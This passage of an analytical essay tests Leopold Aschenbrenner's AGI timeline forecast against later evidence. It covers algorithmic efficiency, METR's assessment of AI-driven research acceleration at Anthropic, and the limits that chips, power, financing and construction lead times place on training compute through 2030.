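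Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, before training runs have grown much. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The measured gain is 3.3x. At the 2025 scale, the new methods might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5x. Using the smaller gain lowers efficiency growth from 0.52 to 0.40 OOMs a year, which is noticeable but not enough to invalidate the forecast. Real figures would have to come from the companies. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test the effect and assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale.

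Research also needs compute, because someone has to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company doubles both research compute and labor, its rate of progress doubles. Doubling labor alone raises the rate by only 46%, and the company would need 3.5 times the labor to double it. The exponents are assumptions, but they show why the "no growth" row in the table can describe two very different situations. A company that keeps its final training runs small while spending more on experiments may keep improving its methods. If its total computing power stops growing, efficiency gains should slow too.

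### Why this decade

Aschenbrenner used to doubt that AGI would come soon, since nothing seemed special about the present decade. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty should be about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI requires, not how many years. He expects more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s, far more than Moore's law delivered in any decade. After that he expects much slower growth, because spending can't keep multiplying, chipmakers will have used up the gains from specializing in AI, and most of the available talent will already work in the field.

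Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs between 0 and 15 OOMs beyond GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. At 1 OOM a year, the first eight years cover 8 of the 15 OOMs, which gives a 53% chance of AGI by early 2031. If growth then falls to a quarter of an OOM a year, the remaining 7 OOMs take 28 years. The chance of AGI arriving in any given year drops from 6.7% before the slowdown to 1.7% after it.

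The argument implies that AGI is more likely to arrive in the late 2020s than at any other time, but not that it will probably arrive by then. If the requirement could be as high as 30 orders of magnitude, the chance of AGI by early 2031 falls to 27%. The argument is also weaker if the period of fast growth ends early.

### The forecast against the evidence

A June 2025 audit of the essay's numbers found them roughly on track. Investment, chip production and electricity use had grown about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, but AI revenue was several months behind and the largest confirmed training jobs used fewer chips than projected. For algorithmic efficiency, the audit combined published improvements since GPT-4 into a gain of 3.5x to 10x and converted that to 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. It mistakenly spread the gain over 15 months, though GPT-4 was 27 months old. Over 27 months, the rate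 is 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, below Aschenbrenner's 0.5, although improvements that companies kept secret would raise it.

The best evidence on whether AI can do AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is based on Anthropic's version of an index built with Ho and colleagues' method, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

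*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

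The 80% is open to dispute. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute separately brings AI's share below half. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the faster pace in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still in use. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning training, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain later. If so, the faster pace is weak evidence about whether AI can do a researcher's work.

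Anthropic's figures on code suggest that AI is a real help, at least with programming. Its staff contributed eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but some colleagues reject this conclusion.

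Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, with AI as a plausible cause. It said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has.

Even a true doubling would be less than Aschenbrenner predicted. He thought millions of automated researchers could make algorithmic progress at least ten times faster, fitting a decade of it into a year or less. At Anthropic, engineers still direct the models and review their code. However, his deadline is still a year away, and his forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2024, when Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060.

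Whether the current pace lasts may depend on compute. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the time horizons of the best models have been growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, because developers then can't expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute.

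## What limits further growth: time, chips, power and money

Epoch AI has divided the growth in training compute among the ten largest models since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | In OOMs per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.23 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 0.18 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 0.15 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year. Epoch measured 4.2x directly, and the two figures differ because many models lack data on at least one factor. Utilisation may also have improved by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had estimates of it.

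### Longer runs

Run length has the clearest limit. A developer that trains one model for two years is stuck with the methods it started with, so a competitor that starts a year later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, and in its most aggressive scenario, runs shouldn't exceed six months.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 72 days, and outsiders think GPT-4 took about 100 days. Stretching a 100-day run to a year multiplies its compute by 3.65, or 0.56 orders of magnitude. That is slightly more than one year of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate, and developers can make this gain only once.

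If training runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they will last a year in about 2029. Epoch AI expects their length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because fast-moving companies want short development cycles. This forecast appears in Epoch's summary of *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper on the electricity that training needs, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) produced with Epoch.

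If training runs stop getting longer, the other two factors in the table give growth of 2.4x a year, or 0.38 OOMs. Epoch also calculated how much compute the same models could have used if their hardware had always run for exactly one year. That figure grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. Aschenbrenner's 3.16x is close to the higher of these two estimates. To sustain growth of 4x or 5x a year without longer runs, developers would have to add computing power faster than they have so far.

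### The world's supply of chips

The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, growth of the total will eventually slow to that rate.

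Once training runs stop getting longer, a run whose compute grows faster than the total stock of computing power must use a rising share of that stock. The table shows how much that share would change over five years.

| Growth of the largest run | If the stock grows 3.3x a year | If the stock grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 4x a year | 2.6 times | 10 times |
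| 5x a year | 8 times | 32 times |

At Aschenbrenner's rate, the largest training run roughly keeps pace with a chip stock growing 3.3x a year. Even the figure in the bottom right corner of the table is less alarming than it looks, because the largest run's share of the stock starts tiny. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, 400 times the training compute of Grok 4.

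The tighter limit is on how many chips one company can get, since it also needs them for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's operating total, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably still less than half.

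The leading labs can therefore outgrow the industry for a while. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept outgrowing the world at that rate, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

Whether chipmakers can speed up production depends mostly on the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Packaging joins stacks of this memory to the logic dies that do the arithmetic, and most leading AI chips rely on a packaging process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. They can get more logic by outbidding phone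 makers, but they already use nearly all the packaging, so additional packaging has to come from new plants. Memory makers can convert lines that produce ordinary memory, and much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory in 2024 came from such conversions.

Chip packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory may have become scarcer than packaging, or newer chips may carry more memory.

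Aschenbrenner expected both bottlenecks but thought they would be comparatively easy to overcome, and so far he has been right. He doubted, though, that new chips would bring more major gains in computing power per dollar, because designers had already specialized chips for AI and moved to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

### Power

Aschenbrenner considers power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. In Situational Awareness he also estimates what his projected clusters would cost and how much power they would need:

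| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

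The row for 2026 has held up well. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, the most of any data center, and Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. Amazon's New Carlisle site, slightly smaller than Prometheus, has 1.1 GW of power and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Plans for 2028 are somewhat behind his trend, which gives about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. The largest site Epoch expects by then has 3.7 million.

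His power figures for later years are probably too high, because he assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year, very close to his rate. But the record for electrical capacity has doubled only every ten months, or 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing power per watt has therefore grown about 1.4x a year. If both trends continued to August 2030, the largest site would have about 110 million H100-equivalents and need around 40 GW.

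EPRI and Epoch forecast that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, and they consider more than 100 GW plausible for all the world's AI data centers combined. Aschenbrenner's table has a single cluster using that much. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) projects that data centers of every kind will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could supply 100 GW with natural gas. He calculates that this would take about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year. He thinks the real obstacles are climate commitments and slow permitting. Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* supports him on cost. It estimates that paying for its own gas plants would have added about 20% to a developer's chip costs in 2024, and would add 40%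 by 2030. But new transmission lines take about ten years, the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid had reached five years, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Building plants next to the data center avoids some of these delays.

### The largest run possible by 2030

Epoch's 2024 study estimated how large a training run each bottleneck would allow by the end of the decade:

| Limit | Supply available | Largest run |
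|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Communication delays | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The limit in the last row exists because each update to the model depends on the previous one and takes some minimum time, even though chips can process many examples at once.

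Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents and about 6 GW. Epoch based the power figure on Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long, so it would need only about 200 times as much power.

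A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. If growth is counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest run would reach that size in early 2031 at Aschenbrenner's rate, in late 2029 at 4x a year and in late 2028 at 5x.

The necessary chips look more attainable than they did in 2024. Epoch assumed that one lab could get about 20% of the world's chips, so for a lab to have 20 million H100-equivalents, the world would need around 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and if the stock grows between 2.5x and 3.3x a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027. If the largest site's chip capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 20 million in early 2029, which is in time for the 4x schedule but too late for the 5x one. To train sooner, a developer would have to spread the run over several sites. Epoch thinks the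 network connections for this are much easier to provide than the power.

### Money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found slower growth, 1.9x a year, in the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers. The labs' total compute bills have grown faster than either, by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's bill, including other infrastructure, was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

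Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, enough in principle to cover compute at the third-quarter rate of almost $40 billion a year. But two more years of growth at 4x a year would bring that bill to about $640 billion. Aschenbrenner expected a company like Google or Microsoft to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, and thought this would persuade big technology companies to invest hundreds of billions each.

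They have started doing so with less revenue than that. He projected that worldwide AI investment would reach $500 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the annual rate to approach $1 trillion. In June, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would need savings, loans or new investors to keep expanding.

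Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

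Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The deals show that a lab can borrow far more than it earns, but they depend on suppliers that profit from selling more chips. Broadcom is insuring its own customer, and it would have to pay just when demand for its products was falling.

Over the longer term, growth rates matter more than any one deal. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Once runs stop getting longer, the cost of the hardware behind the largest run must therefore grow 2.4x a year for compute to keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year. Compute growth of 4x a year would require hardware costs to grow 3.1x, and 5x would require 3.8x. The big cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year. Spending on the largest runs can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the total, but only for a limited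 time. Epoch thinks that after that, investment could keep up only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy.

### Construction times and prices

Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates the delay between planning and use at different levels of investment:

| Investment | What it requires | Lead time |
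|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects mean longer waits between rounds. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing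 5x a year for another year or two if labs moved chips from other work to training.

Events since then haven't fitted this forecast very well. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's lenders committed their money before its revenue took off. Builders now finish some of the largest sites less than two years after starting on empty land. The forecast could still prove right, since chip factories have the longest lead times and the industry has so far grown largely by expanding existing ones.

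The price of an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in 2026, and demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year while supply grew 3x to 4x, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). High prices should help increase supply, because they give chipmakers a reason to add packaging lines and let data centers outbid other users of electricity. But a new factory or transmission line still takes years. High prices also make it more tempting to use chips to serve paying customers instead of for a giant training run.

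Labs can also choose to slow down, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next pre-training run to January 2027, but a delay of weeks has little effect on growth measured over years.

### Which limit binds first

In 2024, Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI both named power as the main limit on further growth, and Epoch ranked chips second. Both thought that money and determination could expand the power supply, and Epoch considered it more flexible than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated. In September 2025, Epoch's *AI in 2030* named investor sentiment and regulation, alongside chips and energy, as the most credible causes of a departure from the trend. The 2026 work on the labs' share of compute suggests that total chip production, and the capital to expand it, will limit growth in a few years.

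The 2026 account fits the recent evidence best. Power at the largest site is still growing 2.3x a year and lenders are still lending, but growth in new chip capacity has slowed to 2.5x a year. So far the slowdown hardly constrains the largest training run, because the leading labs can still take a bigger share of the world's chips. By about 2029 they may have used up much of that room, and runs may be close to a year long. Sustaining Aschenbrenner's rate would then require chip production to grow somewhat faster than it does now, and sustaining 5x a year would require it to grow twice as fast.
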